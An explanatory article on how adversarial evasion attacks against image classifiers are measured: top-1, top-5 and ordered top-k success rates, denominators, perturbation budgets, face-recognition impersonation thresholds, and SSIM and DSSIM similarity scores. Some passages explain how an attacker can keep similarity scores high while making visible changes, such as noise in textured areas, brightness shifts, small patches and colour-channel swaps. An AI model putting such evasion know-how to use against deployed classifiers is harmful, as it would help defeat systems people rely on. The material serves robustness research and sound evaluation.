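# Measuring adversarial evasion attacks: top-k success, confidence shifts and image similarity

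## What an evasion attack is and what is measured

An evasion attack alters an input at the time of use so that a trained machine-learning model gives a wrong output. The altered input is called an adversarial example. The most studied case is a photograph with slightly changed pixels, in which a person still sees a robin but the model outputs a different label. In its taxonomy of attacks, the US standards agency NIST (2025) traces evasion attacks to work on spam filters in 2004 and earlier, and dates the first gradient-based methods against neural networks to 2013.

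Researchers measure whether an evasion attack changed the model's answer, how far it shifted the model's confidence, and what it took to do so, usually some damage to the image. These results are hard to compare across studies because each measurement depends on settings that a headline percentage doesn't show.

### From pixels to a ranked list of labels

An image classifier has a fixed list of labels. CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs, has ten of them, and ImageNet, a larger and more detailed set, has a thousand. The classifier takes in the pixel values and computes one raw score, or logit, for each label. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax then turns the logits z₁, …, zₘ into values that behave like probabilities:

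pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₘ))

Every pᵢ lies between 0 and 1, and they sum to 1. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) uses essentially this notation and defines the classifier's answer as the label with the largest p. Top-k success is measured by sorting the labels by p and evaluating the attack on the k highest instead of only the first.

Suppose a classifier with three labels gives a picture the logits 4 for robin, 2 for goldfinch and 1 for lion. Softmax turns these into about 84, 11 and 4 per cent. The 84 per cent is the model's confidence in the label robin, but softmax does not guarantee that labels with 84 per cent confidence are right 84 per cent of the time.

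Softmax keeps the order of the logits, but the size of a change in confidence doesn't show whether the top answer has changed. If an attack moves the logits to 3.0, 2.9 and 1.0, confidence in robin falls from 84 to 49 per cent and the answer is still robin. Swapping the first two logits then changes the answer to goldfinch, while confidence in robin drops by only about five more points. A count of changed answers would not include the first step, even though that step accounts for most of the loss in confidence.

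### The attacker's goal and access

Evasion and poisoning are two broad ways to corrupt a model's predictions. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself. NIST places poisoning in the training stage and evasion after deployment. Backdoor attacks involve both stages, because the attacker plants a trigger during training and uses it later. The effect of an evasion attack is fairly easy to isolate because the model stays fixed. If the model has no random component, any difference between its outputs before and after the attack comes from the change to the input.

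An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a specific wrong label chosen in advance. The success rate of a targeted attack depends on how that label is chosen. Carlini and Wagner report results for three choices of target: a random one, the easiest for each image, and the hardest. If a classifier is right on only 80 per cent of unaltered images, the easiest-target attack needs no change on the remaining 20 per cent. In some applications, most errors are of no use to an attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of malware detection, where the error that matters is a malicious program being classified as benign.

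Attackers also differ in how much access they have to the model. With white-box access, the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters and can calculate how each pixel influences the output. With black-box access, as NIST uses the term, the attacker can at most submit inputs and read the outputs, which may include confidence scores or give only the final label. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 such queries. An attacker can also use a transfer attack, building adversarial examples against a substitute model and then trying them on the real one.

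Papers define "black-box" and "gray-box" differently, however. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) classifies query attacks as "gray-box" and reserves "black-box" for transfer attacks. A black-box success rate may therefore describe an attacker who queried the model hundreds of times in one paper and an attacker who never queried it in another. A threat model is the full set of assumptions about an attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in physical systems, warns against comparing success rates directly across threat models, and the advice applies equally to still images.

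### How large a change

Most studies limit the attacker to small changes, and they measure the size of a change with a distance between the original and altered images. This is usually a norm distance, which depends only on how much each pixel changes. For example, an attack on a grey image of four pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, might raise the first pixel by 0.03, lower the third by 0.04 and leave the other two unchanged.

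- The L0 distance counts the changed pixels, so here it is 2.
- The L2 distance is the root of the summed squares: √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05.
- The L-infinity distance is the largest single change, 0.04.

A perturbation budget is the largest distance allowed between the original image and the altered one. Budgets often appear as fractions of 255, because image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 lets an attack change any number of pixels, moving each colour value by up to 8 in either direction, about 3 per cent of the full range. A value of 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128.

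The same per-pixel budget allows a larger L2 distance on a larger image. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so an attack that changes every value by 8/255 produces an L2 distance of about 1.7. On a 224 × 224 ImageNet picture, the distance is about 12.2, seven times as large. The usual budgets also differ between the datasets. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, treat 8/255 as the standard for CIFAR-10, while Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, work with ImageNet models trained and tested at 4/255. Much smaller changes can fool undefended models. Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a step of 1/255.

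### The standard attack

The usual baseline is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* as the strongest attack that uses gradients alone. PGD starts from a point inside the budget, often a random one. It calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel would increase the model's loss (a number that grows as the model does worse on the true label), moves every pixel a small fixed step in that direction, and brings any pixel that has left the budget back within it. It repeats this for a set number of steps, commonly 20 or 100.

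Mądry and colleagues based their case on running PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of five images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and from CIFAR-10. The runs ended at many different points with very similar losses, which suggests that a better starting point would seldom have helped. This evidence covers only gradient methods on the models they tried, and a defence can still defeat PGD by making the gradients uninformative. Many evaluations therefore add AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes as widely considered the most reliable benchmark.

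The choice of attack can matter a lot, because a different attack might succeed where one has failed. Defensive distillation, an early defence, cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Carlini and Wagner then wrote new attacks that succeeded against it every time.

### The three questions

Evaluators first check whether the output changed as intended. The attack success rate is the share of attempted inputs that meet a stated success condition. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues note that practice varies on which inputs count as attempted. Jung and Szyller count only images that the model classified correctly before the attack. They distinguish this rate from robust accuracy, the share of the whole test set that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, divide successful adversarial examples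 by all adversarial examples and set no condition on the originals.

The way success is counted makes a sizeable difference. Reznik and colleagues list results for a ResNet-101, a common type of image network, on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The model gets 710 right when the pictures are unaltered, 465 under 100 steps of PGD and 422 under AutoAttack. AutoAttack overturned 288 correct answers, which is a success rate of about 41 per cent by Jung and Szyller's definition. Counting every picture the model gets wrong under attack, including the 290 it got wrong to begin with, gives 58 per cent. Robust accuracy is 42 per cent under either count, so it is probably the safer figure to compare when a paper doesn't state its denominator.

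A confidence delta measures how far an attack moves the model's confidence in a label. Guo and colleagues show a photograph that a classifier labels a robin with 98.23 per cent confidence but gets wrong after a single gradient step within 4/255, so high initial confidence evidently did not prevent the error. The delta has to compare confidence in the same label before and after the attack. Comparing 98 per cent for robin with, say, 60 per cent for the new wrong label would mix the fall of one label with the rise of another.

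An evaluation also has to account for how much the attack changes the image. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues describe two common designs. One sets a limit on the distance between the original and altered images and measures how badly the model does within that limit. The other measures the smallest distance at which the attack succeeds, averaged over images. A study that uses the first design cannot show how small a change would have been enough. Norm distances are also only a rough measure of what people see, as Carlini and Wagner concede, and many studies add similarity scores such as SSIM, its inverted form DSSIM, or the learned distance LPIPS. Attackers may also need queries, computing time and access to the model, and they may risk detection.

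### Whether the original label still holds

These measurements are valid only if a person would still give the altered image its original label, and researchers usually report success rates without checking this. If the alteration turns a picture of a 3 into a picture of a 5, a model that answers "5" is correct. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues explicitly state this condition as the assumption behind small budgets. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) formalize it in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, using O(x) for the label people would give to an image x. The standard definition requires an altered image x* within the budget on which the model changes its answer, with the assumption that O(x*) = O(x).

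They then looked for counterexamples among MNIST digits, and counted a success when more than 70 per cent of the people asked agreed on a new label. At an L-infinity budget of 0.3, their automated method succeeded on 21 per cent of images. At 0.4, it succeeded on 37 per cent, and changes made by hand succeeded on 88 per cent. One model was mathematically guaranteed to keep the correct test-set label on 87 per cent of images for any change up to 0.4. It agreed with people on 12 per cent of the handmade examples, because it kept the original label, as guaranteed, when people had chosen a new one.

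These budgets are roughly ten times 8/255, and a digit is easier to redraw than a photograph, so we should not assume the percentages hold in other settings. More generally, the same paper shows that a distance that always placed same-label images closer together than different-label ones would be as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. One could use such a distance to classify any new image by its nearest labelled neighbour, so no simple norm will have this property.

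A robust model also cannot replace the human judge. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust classifiers disagreed, and had 60 people choose between the two labels. Each model predicted individual choices at about chance (48.6 to 51.3 per cent) on the images built to make it disagree with another model, while the majority view of other participants predicted them 85.0 to 86.8 per cent of the time.

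The most direct check for photographs at 8/255 comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). Their best model was still first on the main public CIFAR-10 leaderboard according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). Under AutoAttack, the model misclassified 2,629 of 10,000 test images. Three people and GPT-4 then labelled those images. Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 of them as invalid because at most one of the four raters chose the original label and no person chose it with high confidence. For 39 per cent of the invalid images, most of the people made the same wrong choice as the model. If people labelled all the other images correctly, their accuracy on the full attacked set would be about 90 per cent.

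The study is small, and all three human raters belonged to the research team. The 727 are also not an exact share of successful attacks, because the model misclassifies about 630 of the 10,000 images without any attack. Earlier work that Bartoldson and colleagues cite found that attacks on robust models fool people more readily than attacks on ordinary ones, so the problem may well be milder for undefended classifiers. Still, removing the invalid images raises this model's accuracy under attack from 73.71 to 79.49 per cent.

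## How top-1, top-5 and top-k success are defined

Researchers have to decide how wrong a model must be about an altered image for the attack to count as a success, even when people would still give the image its original label. Most check only the model's top-ranked label. Others check the top five labels, or the top k, which can give very different success rates for the same altered images.

Let x be the original image, y its true label and x′ the altered image, and let Tₖ(x′) be the set of k labels that the model ranks highest on x′. An untargeted attack achieves top-k success if y is not in Tₖ(x′). For k = 1 this is ordinary misclassification, while for k = 5 the true label must rank sixth or lower.

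For a given set of altered images, this success rate cannot rise as k grows, because Tₖ₊₁(x′) contains every label in Tₖ(x′), so a true label missing from the larger set is also missing from the smaller one. The rule does not cover attacks built separately for each k, and an attack built for a larger k can succeed more often at a smaller k than an attack built for that smaller k. In *Geometry-Inspired Top-k Adversarial Perturbations*, Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020) tested universal perturbations, which are single noise patterns that an attacker adds unchanged to every image. On the classifier MobileNetV2, a pattern built for top-3 success had a success rate of 91.5 per cent at top-1, 87.9 at top-2 and 85.5 at top-3. A pattern built for top-1 had a success rate of 88.5 per cent at top-1.

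Reza, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *GSBAK*, use a form of the condition that also shows how close an attack came. Their margin is the probability of the k-th most probable wrong label minus the probability of the true label. It is positive when at least k wrong labels outrank the true one, which is top-k success. Suppose that after an attack on a photograph of a robin, a four-label classifier gives goldfinch 40 per cent, lion 25, robin 20 and crane 15. The margin is 20 points at k = 1, 5 points at k = 2 and −5 points at k = 3, so the attack succeeds at top-1 and top-2 but not at top-3.

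### Why researchers count five labels

Top-5 scoring began as a way to judge classifiers fairly. Each ImageNet photograph has one official label, but it may show several objects from the list, and some of the thousand labels are hard to tell apart. The ImageNet competition therefore allowed five guesses and counted an error only if none of them matched the official label. Tursynbek and colleagues argue that attackers also have a practical reason to consider more than the top label, because search engines and commercial image-recognition services often return several likely labels. An attack that only swaps the first two may change little for the user.

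CIFAR-10 has 10 classes and ImageNet has 1,000. A top-5 success therefore means that the model ranks the true label in the bottom half of the classes on CIFAR-10, but only outside the top 0.5% on ImageNet, so top-5 success rates on the two datasets are not comparable.

A top-1 attack can succeed by swapping two labels that many people would confuse. In one example from Reza and colleagues, the classifier ResNet-101 gives a photograph of a cicada the labels cicada, leafhopper, lacewing, cricket and grasshopper, in that order. After a top-1 attack, the top five labels are the same, but leafhopper is first and cicada second. In another example, an attack changes ResNet-50's top label from loggerhead to leatherback turtle, and loggerhead drops to second. Both attacks succeed at top-1 but fail at top-5, because the original label is still among the top five. Such swaps are probably common, because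 strong attacks aim for them. According to *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, the targeted attacks within AutoAttack try only the nine wrong labels to which the model assigns the highest confidence.

Zhang and Wu (2019), in *Adversarial Distillation for Ordered Top-k Attacks*, measured how far different attacks push the true label down a ResNet-50's ranked predictions on ImageNet. A long run of Carlini and Wagner's attack achieved 100 per cent top-1 success, but the true label's average rank was 2.6 and it stayed in the top five on 87 per cent of images, so top-5 success was 13 per cent. Ten steps of PGD also achieved 100 per cent top-1 success, but left the true label in the top five on only 6.7 per cent of images.

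This does not make PGD the better attack. Carlini and Wagner's method searches for the smallest change that puts the wrong label first, and its objective doesn't include pushing the true label further down. PGD keeps increasing the model's loss for as many steps as it runs. In Zhang and Wu's top-1 comparison, PGD's average L2 distance was about 14, compared with about 0.5 for the long Carlini–Wagner run.

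### Aiming for chosen labels

At k = 1, a targeted attack succeeds if the model ranks the chosen label first. For larger k, success has at least three possible definitions, and increasing k affects them differently.

| Form | Condition for success | Rate on the same altered images as k grows |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | y is not in Tₖ(x′) | Falls or stays level |
| Lenient targeted | The chosen label t is in Tₖ(x′) | Rises or stays level |
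| Strict targeted | Tₖ(x′) is exactly a chosen set of k wrong labels | Can move either way |
| Ordered targeted | Chosen wrong labels t₁, …, tₖ fill places 1 to k in that order | Falls or stays level, if each longer list extends the shorter one |

The lenient form can count an attack as successful even when the model's top answer is still correct. If an attacker wants lion in the top two and the model ranks an altered robin photograph as robin, lion, goldfinch, the attack succeeds even though the top answer is still robin. A high lenient top-5 rate may therefore be a much weaker result than a high untargeted one.

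Reza and colleagues use the strict form, with a chosen set that excludes the true label. Under this form, the success rate can rise or fall as k grows. For example, suppose the chosen set is {lion} at k = 1 and {lion, goldfinch} at k = 2. If the model ranks goldfinch first and lion second, the attack fails at k = 1 but succeeds at k = 2.

Zhang and Wu introduced the ordered form. Paniagua, Grainger and Wu (2023), in *QuadAttacK*, write it as a chain of inequalities between logits:

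z(t₁) > z(t₂) > … > z(tₖ) > z(j), for every label j that is not on the list.

Every ordered success is also a strict success, and every strict success is also an untargeted top-k success, because the true label is not on the list. The ordered form is much narrower than the strict one because it accepts only one order of the labels. Five labels have 120 possible orders, and twenty have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸.

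Whether the order matters depends on who or what reads the list. Paniagua and colleagues imagine a medical tool that sorts scans into seven levels of cancer risk. An attacker who wants to delay a patient's treatment might replace "Very High" with "Moderate", "Low" and "Minimal", in that order, because a jumbled list could arouse suspicion. The paper's example of an unordered attack is "Low", "Very High", "Minimal". This seems to overstate the contrast, since "Very High" is the original answer and a strict unordered attack on the same three targets would also have removed it from the list. The ordered attack's advantage here is that it avoids lists such as "Minimal", "Moderate", "Low", which matters only if a doctor or a program looks below first place.

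The definitions are less settled for images with several true labels. Reza and colleagues' formal condition for an untargeted attack is met once at least one true label has dropped out of the top k, but the margin they use to guide the attack is positive only when all of them have. The two criteria agree when an image has a single true label. The difference doesn't affect their results, because they ran only targeted attacks on multi-label images. Other variants exist, including a 2022 definition of top-5 success that involves two models.

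### Which images count

Suppose researchers attack a classifier on 1,000 images, of which it classifies 760 correctly beforehand. After the attack it misclassifies 570 of the 760, and on 228 of them the true label has also left the top five. These counts support several headline figures:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 success on images the model first got right | 570 / 760 | 75% |
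| Top-5 success on the same images | 228 / 760 | 30% |
| Top-1 success as a share of all images | 570 / 1,000 | 57% |
| Error rate under attack, if the other 240 stay wrong | 810 / 1,000 | 81% |

The 81 per cent includes 240 errors that the attacker did not cause, so it is not an attack success rate as defined in the first row.

Top-5 success raises a further difficulty, because the model can misclassify an image at top-1 and still have the true label in its top five. Suppose this happens on 160 of the 240 images. Researchers could reasonably use all 920 images whose true label was in the top five before the attack as the denominator. If the attack pushes the true label out of the top five on 94 of the extra 160, the top-5 rate becomes 322 / 920, or 35 per cent. The rule that success cannot rise with k no longer applies, because the top-1 and top-5 rates now have different denominators.

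Another option is to divide by the number of images the attack produces. *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification* (Cao and Gong, 2017) defines the success rate as the fraction of generated adversarial examples that succeed. Some of the attacks it describes search for the smallest change that works and return a failure if they find none. If an attack returned an image in only 600 of our 760 cases and 570 of those succeeded, leaving out the 160 cases with no image would raise the rate from 75 to 95 per cent.

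Studies can also differ in the reference label they use. Tursynbek and colleagues compare the altered image's labels with the model's top prediction for the original image, not with the true label. If the model labels a robin as a goldfinch and the attack changes that label to robin, their top-1 formula counts the attack as a success. This problem doesn't arise if the study includes only images that the model originally classified correctly, because the two reference labels are then the same.

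*Fast LapSum* (2026) also uses the model's original answer as its reference, and measures success only after rounding the altered image to the 8-bit colour values used in ordinary image files. This is sensible because rounding can undo a very small change. The K in its results is the number of altered pixels, not the number of ranked labels, so a success rate of 92.6 per cent on ResNet-50 at K = 100 means top-1 success with 100 altered pixels.

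A success condition normally also includes a perturbation budget, unless the researchers plot success against the budget. Reza and colleagues point out that two of the attacks they compare, SimBA-DCT and PPBA, limit only the number of queries. Such an attack can achieve a high success rate with changes that would exceed another study's distance limit.

### Sampling error

A success rate measured on a few hundred images is an estimate. If an attack succeeds on a share p of n images, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 75 per cent of 760 images, this is 1.6 percentage points, which gives a 95 per cent interval of about 3 points either way. The interval around the 30 per cent top-5 rate is slightly wider.

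Every top-5 success is also a top-1 success, so the gap between the two rates is the share of images on which the true label drops from first place but stays in the top five. In the example this is 342 of 760 images, or 45 per cent, with an interval of about 3.5 points either way. Treating the rates as if they came from two independent samples of the same size would widen the interval to about 4.5 points either way.

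Many top-k experiments use only 100 images, for which the interval around 75 per cent is about 8.5 points either way. The formula breaks down at the extremes, giving an error of zero for 100 successes out of 100, even though an attack with a true success rate of 97 per cent would get that result about one time in twenty. The interval also leaves out variation from random starting points and from the choice of model, which researchers can only estimate by repeating the experiment.

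### What happens as k rises

Reza and colleagues give the most detailed figures for small k. They attacked a ResNet-50 using only its output probabilities, with 1,000 ImageNet images for each type of attack. The table shows success rates in per cent for each L2 limit and number of queries. The targeted attacks use the strict form.

| k | Untargeted, L2 ≤ 1, 5,000 queries | Untargeted, L2 ≤ 1, 30,000 queries | Untargeted, L2 ≤ 4, 30,000 queries | Targeted, L2 ≤ 4, 40,000 queries |
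|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.4 | 87.9 | 100.0 | 98.6 |
| 2 | 40.5 | 74.8 | 100.0 | 92.0 |
| 3 | 30.5 | 67.8 | 99.6 | 78.8 |
| 4 | 24.7 | 61.3 | 99.4 | 63.4 |

Success falls as k rises in every column, but how far it falls depends heavily on the budget. With the looser L2 limit and 30,000 queries, untargeted top-4 success is almost as high as top-1 success. The attack method also matters. Under the conditions of the last column, the success rate of Reza and colleagues' top-k version of the older Square Attack fell from 79.6 to 19.7 per cent. A low top-k rate is therefore weak evidence that a model resists top-k attacks in general.

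A larger k can also reveal differences between models with similar top-1 success rates. Reza and colleagues ran targeted attacks with an L2 limit of 8 and 40,000 queries, using 100 images per model. The top-1 success rate was 96 per cent against an Inception-v3 trained on adversarial examples and 100 per cent against a ResNet-50 trained partly on stylised images. At top-4, the rates were 32 and 89 per cent. With this sample size, the 4-point gap could easily be due to chance, unlike the 57-point gap. The models differ in both architecture and training, so the comparison does not show which caused the difference.

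For still larger k, they allowed an L2 distance of 20, well above the maximum of about 12 that an L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows on a 224 × 224 image. Even so, strict targeted success fell from 98 per cent at k = 5 to 69 per cent at k = 10 and 11 per cent at k = 20. Their untargeted rates for large k were higher, at 84 per cent for k = 10 and 30 per cent for k = 50. Unlike the rates in the table, these count an attack as successful only if none of the model's original k labels remain in the new top k. This is harder than removing the true label alone, so these figures probably understate ordinary untargeted success.

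Attackers with full access to the model can succeed at larger values of k. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations*, Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu (2025) make how many labels an attack can place in order one of their two main questions. They report that the earlier ordered method often failed completely above k = 10, and that theirs works up to k = 20 with only 60 optimisation steps. The ordered condition is harder than the strict one, so limited access seems to explain at least part of the steep fall in Reza and colleagues' targeted results.

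When an attack has enough computing time, a larger k increases the change to the image instead of lowering the success rate. Zhang and Wu ran long searches against ResNet-50 with randomly chosen targets, and every attack succeeded at both top-1 and ordered top-5. From top-1 to ordered top-5, the average L2 distance rose from 0.52 to 2.16 for the Carlini–Wagner attack and its top-5 extension, and from 0.47 to 1.35 for Zhang and Wu's own method. When they cut each search from 1,000 steps to 30, the Carlini–Wagner attack still succeeded 99.9 per cent of the time at top-1, but only 29.3 per cent at ordered top-5.

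The choice of target labels can matter as much as k. In the short searches, the extended Carlini–Wagner attack achieved ordered top-5 success on 93 per cent of images when the targets were the five wrong labels the model already ranked highest, and on 13.4 per cent when they were the five it ranked lowest. In the long searches it always succeeded, but the lowest-ranked labels required three times the L2 distance. Reza and colleagues took each target set from the model's top k labels on another photograph. Such labels tend to go together, which probably makes them easier to reach than a random set.

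A low top-5 rate may also mean only that the attack wasn't built for top-5 success. Tursynbek and colleagues tested DeepFool, an attack that looks for a very small change across the nearest boundary between labels, on CIFAR-10. It scored 100 per cent at top-1 and 0 at top-5. Their extension of DeepFool for k = 3 also scored 100 per cent at top-1 and only 5 per cent at top-5, but the version for k = 5 scored 99.6 per cent at top-5. To interpret a top-k rate, we therefore need to know the k that the attack was built for as well as the k used in scoring. Building the attack for a larger k again required larger changes to the image. Relative to the size of the image, the average L2 distance was about 2.3 times DeepFool's for k = 3 on CIFAR-10, and 2.5 times for k = 5 on ImageNet.

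### Success without a list of labels

Face-recognition systems usually compare photographs instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels, because they have to handle people who were not in the training data. The model f turns each photograph into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the system accepts two photographs as the same person if the similarity between their embeddings passes a threshold. To impersonate someone, an attacker alters a photograph until its embedding is similar enough to that of the target's photograph to pass the threshold.

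Ahmadieh and Karimian (2026), in *DiffAttack*, define the attack success rate as the share of image pairs for which

cos(f(x′), f(x_target)) > τ,

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, and τ is the threshold. They report success at a false-acceptance rate of 0.01, meaning that the system wrongly accepts one in a hundred comparisons between different people. About 1 per cent of ordinary impostor pairs would therefore pass without any attack. Their average success rate was 84.86 per cent, with 95.03 per cent against a model called MobileFace and 94.24 per cent against IRSE50. A stricter false-acceptance rate would require a higher threshold, and for the same altered images the success rate could then only fall or stay level.

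The threshold means little without the false-acceptance rate. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Multi-task Adversarial Attack Against Face Authentication*, measure distance instead of similarity, so an attack succeeds when the distance is at or below the threshold. Their thresholds are about 0.6 for FaceNet and 0.8 for InsightFace. An attack with a distance of 0.7 would fail against FaceNet and succeed against InsightFace. This would not show that InsightFace is more lenient, because the two models place faces differently in their embedding spaces.

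Success also depends on which photograph the system has on file. Wang and colleagues distinguish the image the attacker imitates from the image the target person enrolled. An attacker who has the enrolled photograph can directly reduce the distance the system will check. If the attacker uses another photograph of the same person, the altered image may match that photograph and still be too far from the enrolled one. Wang and colleagues also consider a single altered image that impersonates several people at once. It has to come within the threshold for all of them, so adding another person can never make the attack easier.

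## How SSIM, DSSIM and learned similarity scores are calculated

Most perturbation budgets use norm distances, which count a pixel change the same way wherever it falls, although noise is easier to notice in a clear sky than in gravel. Similarity scores are meant to account for this. The most common is SSIM, the structural similarity index, which compares two images one small region at a time and equals 1 when they are identical. DSSIM reverses the scale, so 0 means identical. LPIPS, a newer score, compares the activations each image produces inside a neural network.

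### The SSIM formula

Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, defined SSIM for a small window at the same position in both images. Call the original window 1 and the altered window 2. The calculation uses their mean brightness, μ₁ and μ₂, and their standard deviations, σ₁ and σ₂, which measure contrast. It also uses their covariance, σ₁₂, which is high when both windows are light and dark in the same places. These values go into three terms:

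- Brightness: l = (2μ₁μ₂ + C₁) / (μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁)
- Contrast: c = (2σ₁σ₂ + C₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂)
- Structure: s = (σ₁₂ + C₃) / (σ₁σ₂ + C₃)

The brightness term is 1 when the two means are equal, and the contrast term is 1 when the two standard deviations are equal. The structure term is close to the ordinary correlation coefficient between the windows, and it is the only one that can be negative. The constants keep the fractions stable when the other values are near zero. For 8-bit images, C₁ is (0.01 × 255)², or about 6.50, and C₂ is (0.03 × 255)², or about 58.52. C₃ is half of C₂, which lets the product of the three terms simplify to

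SSIM = [(2μ₁μ₂ + C₁)(2σ₁₂ + C₂)] / [(μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂)].

The standard window is 11 × 11 pixels, with Gaussian weights that make the central pixels count most. It slides across the image one pixel at a time and gives a local score at each position. The SSIM of the whole image is the unweighted average of these scores. Some papers call this average MSSIM, which is easy to confuse with MS-SSIM, a variant that combines results from five image resolutions.

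### What SSIM's designers tested

Wang and colleagues wanted to predict how people rate images after ordinary processing, especially compression. Their main test used 344 JPEG and JPEG2000 versions of 29 photographs. Between 13 and 25 people, mostly male college students, rated each version on a scale from "Bad" to "Excellent". SSIM predicted the ratings better than the three other measures tested, including one based on mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared pixel differences. None of the images came from an attack on a classifier, and the participants rated quality but weren't asked whether they could tell the altered image from the original.

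Wang and colleagues showed what SSIM adds by comparing images with equal MSE, which for images of a fixed size means equal L2 distance. They made five versions of a photograph of a boat, each with an MSE of about 210, or a typical pixel difference of 14.5 grey levels. SSIM was 0.990 for a uniform shift in brightness, 0.917 for stretched contrast, 0.775 for scattered black and white dots, 0.705 for blur and 0.695 for JPEG compression.

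They also searched for extreme cases, using gradients much as an attack does. Starting from a noisy boat picture with an MSE of 2,500 and an SSIM of 0.30, they adjusted the pixels to raise or lower SSIM while keeping MSE fixed. The highest SSIM they reached was 0.93, and the lowest was −0.54. An MSE of 2,500 is far above the usual attack budgets, and the range would probably be narrower for smaller changes. But an attacker could run the same search to make an altered image score well.

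### Where an attack can place its changes

If an attack adds 8 grey levels to some pixels and subtracts 8 from others, in a pattern unrelated to the picture, the mean brightness stays about the same and the variance (the square of the standard deviation) rises by 8² = 64. The effect on SSIM depends on how much texture the window already has.

| Window and change | Calculation | MSE | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
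| Flat window, noise of ±8 | 58.52 / (64 + 58.52) | 64 | 0.48 |
| Window with standard deviation 50, noise of ±8 | (5,000 + 58.52) / (2,500 + 2,564 + 58.52) | 64 | 0.988 |
| Uniform brightening from 120 to 150 | (36,000 + 6.50) / (14,400 + 22,500 + 6.50) | 900 | 0.976 |

These are idealised values, and with random noise the scores of real windows would scatter around them.

An attack with an SSIM limit can therefore put far more noise into fur, grass or gravel than into a plain wall. For the same loss of SSIM, the textured window in the table can take noise about nine times as strong as the flat one can. This roughly matches human vision, because texture makes noise harder to see.

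The brightening has 14 times the MSE of the noise but lowers SSIM by only 0.024, because it leaves contrast and structure unchanged. An SSIM limit therefore does little to restrict smooth changes in brightness, at least in areas that are not dark. An L-infinity budget of 8/255, by contrast, rules out the brightening but allows the noise in both windows.

Because SSIM is averaged over the image, an attacker can also keep the score high by concentrating the damage in a small area. On a 224 × 224 picture, the 11 × 11 window fits in 214 × 214 = 45,796 positions. An attack that replaces a single 11 × 11 square of pixels affects at most 441 of those windows. Even if all 441 scored 0, the average would still be 0.990. A small but obvious patch can therefore score better than faint noise across the whole picture.

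### The several meanings of DSSIM

DSSIM usually stands for structural dissimilarity, but researchers and software calculate it from SSIM in different ways. The table shows the DSSIM that three common formulas give for the textured window above, whose SSIM is 0.9875 to four decimal places, and the lowest SSIM that would satisfy a DSSIM limit of 0.007 under each formula.

| Formula | DSSIM when SSIM is 0.9875 | Result under a limit of 0.007 | Lowest SSIM allowed |
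|---|---|---|---|
| (1 − SSIM) / 2 | 0.0062 | Pass | 0.986 |
| 1 − SSIM | 0.0125 | Fail | 0.993 |
| 1 / SSIM − 1 | 0.0127 | Fail | 0.993 |

The last two formulas give almost the same value for small changes, so the main difference in practice is whether a study divided by two. In a window with a standard deviation of 50, a limit of 0.007 allows noise of about ±8.5 grey levels under the first formula and ±6 under the others. In a completely flat window, the same limit rules out noise of ±1, the smallest change that an 8-bit image can store, even under the first formula. An attack that stays within this limit must leave most flat areas unchanged or offset the changes there with higher similarity in other windows, since the score is an average.

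*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (Venkataramanan, Wu and colleagues, 2021) defines DSSIM as 1 − SSIM. The third formula, 1 / SSIM − 1, comes from the free image-comparison program dssim. According to its *RGBA Structural Similarity* documentation, the program also compares images at several resolutions, works in a different colour space and combines local scores by a method other than a plain average. Its output can therefore differ from the same formula calculated with standard SSIM. The scale has also changed between versions of the program, so a result needs a version number.

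DSSIM has a different meaning in climate science. *On a structural similarity index approach for floating-point data* (Baker, Pinard and Hammerling, 2022) uses it for "Data SSIM", a version of SSIM for the raw output of climate models. A Data SSIM of 1 means identical, so a higher value means greater similarity.

### Colour, window, scale and software

Even a study that states its DSSIM formula leaves several implementation choices unspecified. Venkataramanan and colleagues call SSIM a "bendable ruler" because popular programs implement it differently. They compared the scores from 13 versions with human ratings of 3,000 images with 24 types of distortion. The rank correlation, which is 1 when the scores and ratings rank the images in the same order, ranged from 0.605 to 0.755.

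The original SSIM method compares only brightness, so software often converts colour images to grey first. A common conversion weights red by about 0.299 and blue by 0.114. If an attack raises every blue value by 40 and lowers every red value by 15, the grey image hardly changes and SSIM stays almost exactly 1, even though the L-infinity distance is 40/255. *Understanding SSIM* (2020) includes pairs of plainly different colours that score about 0.99.

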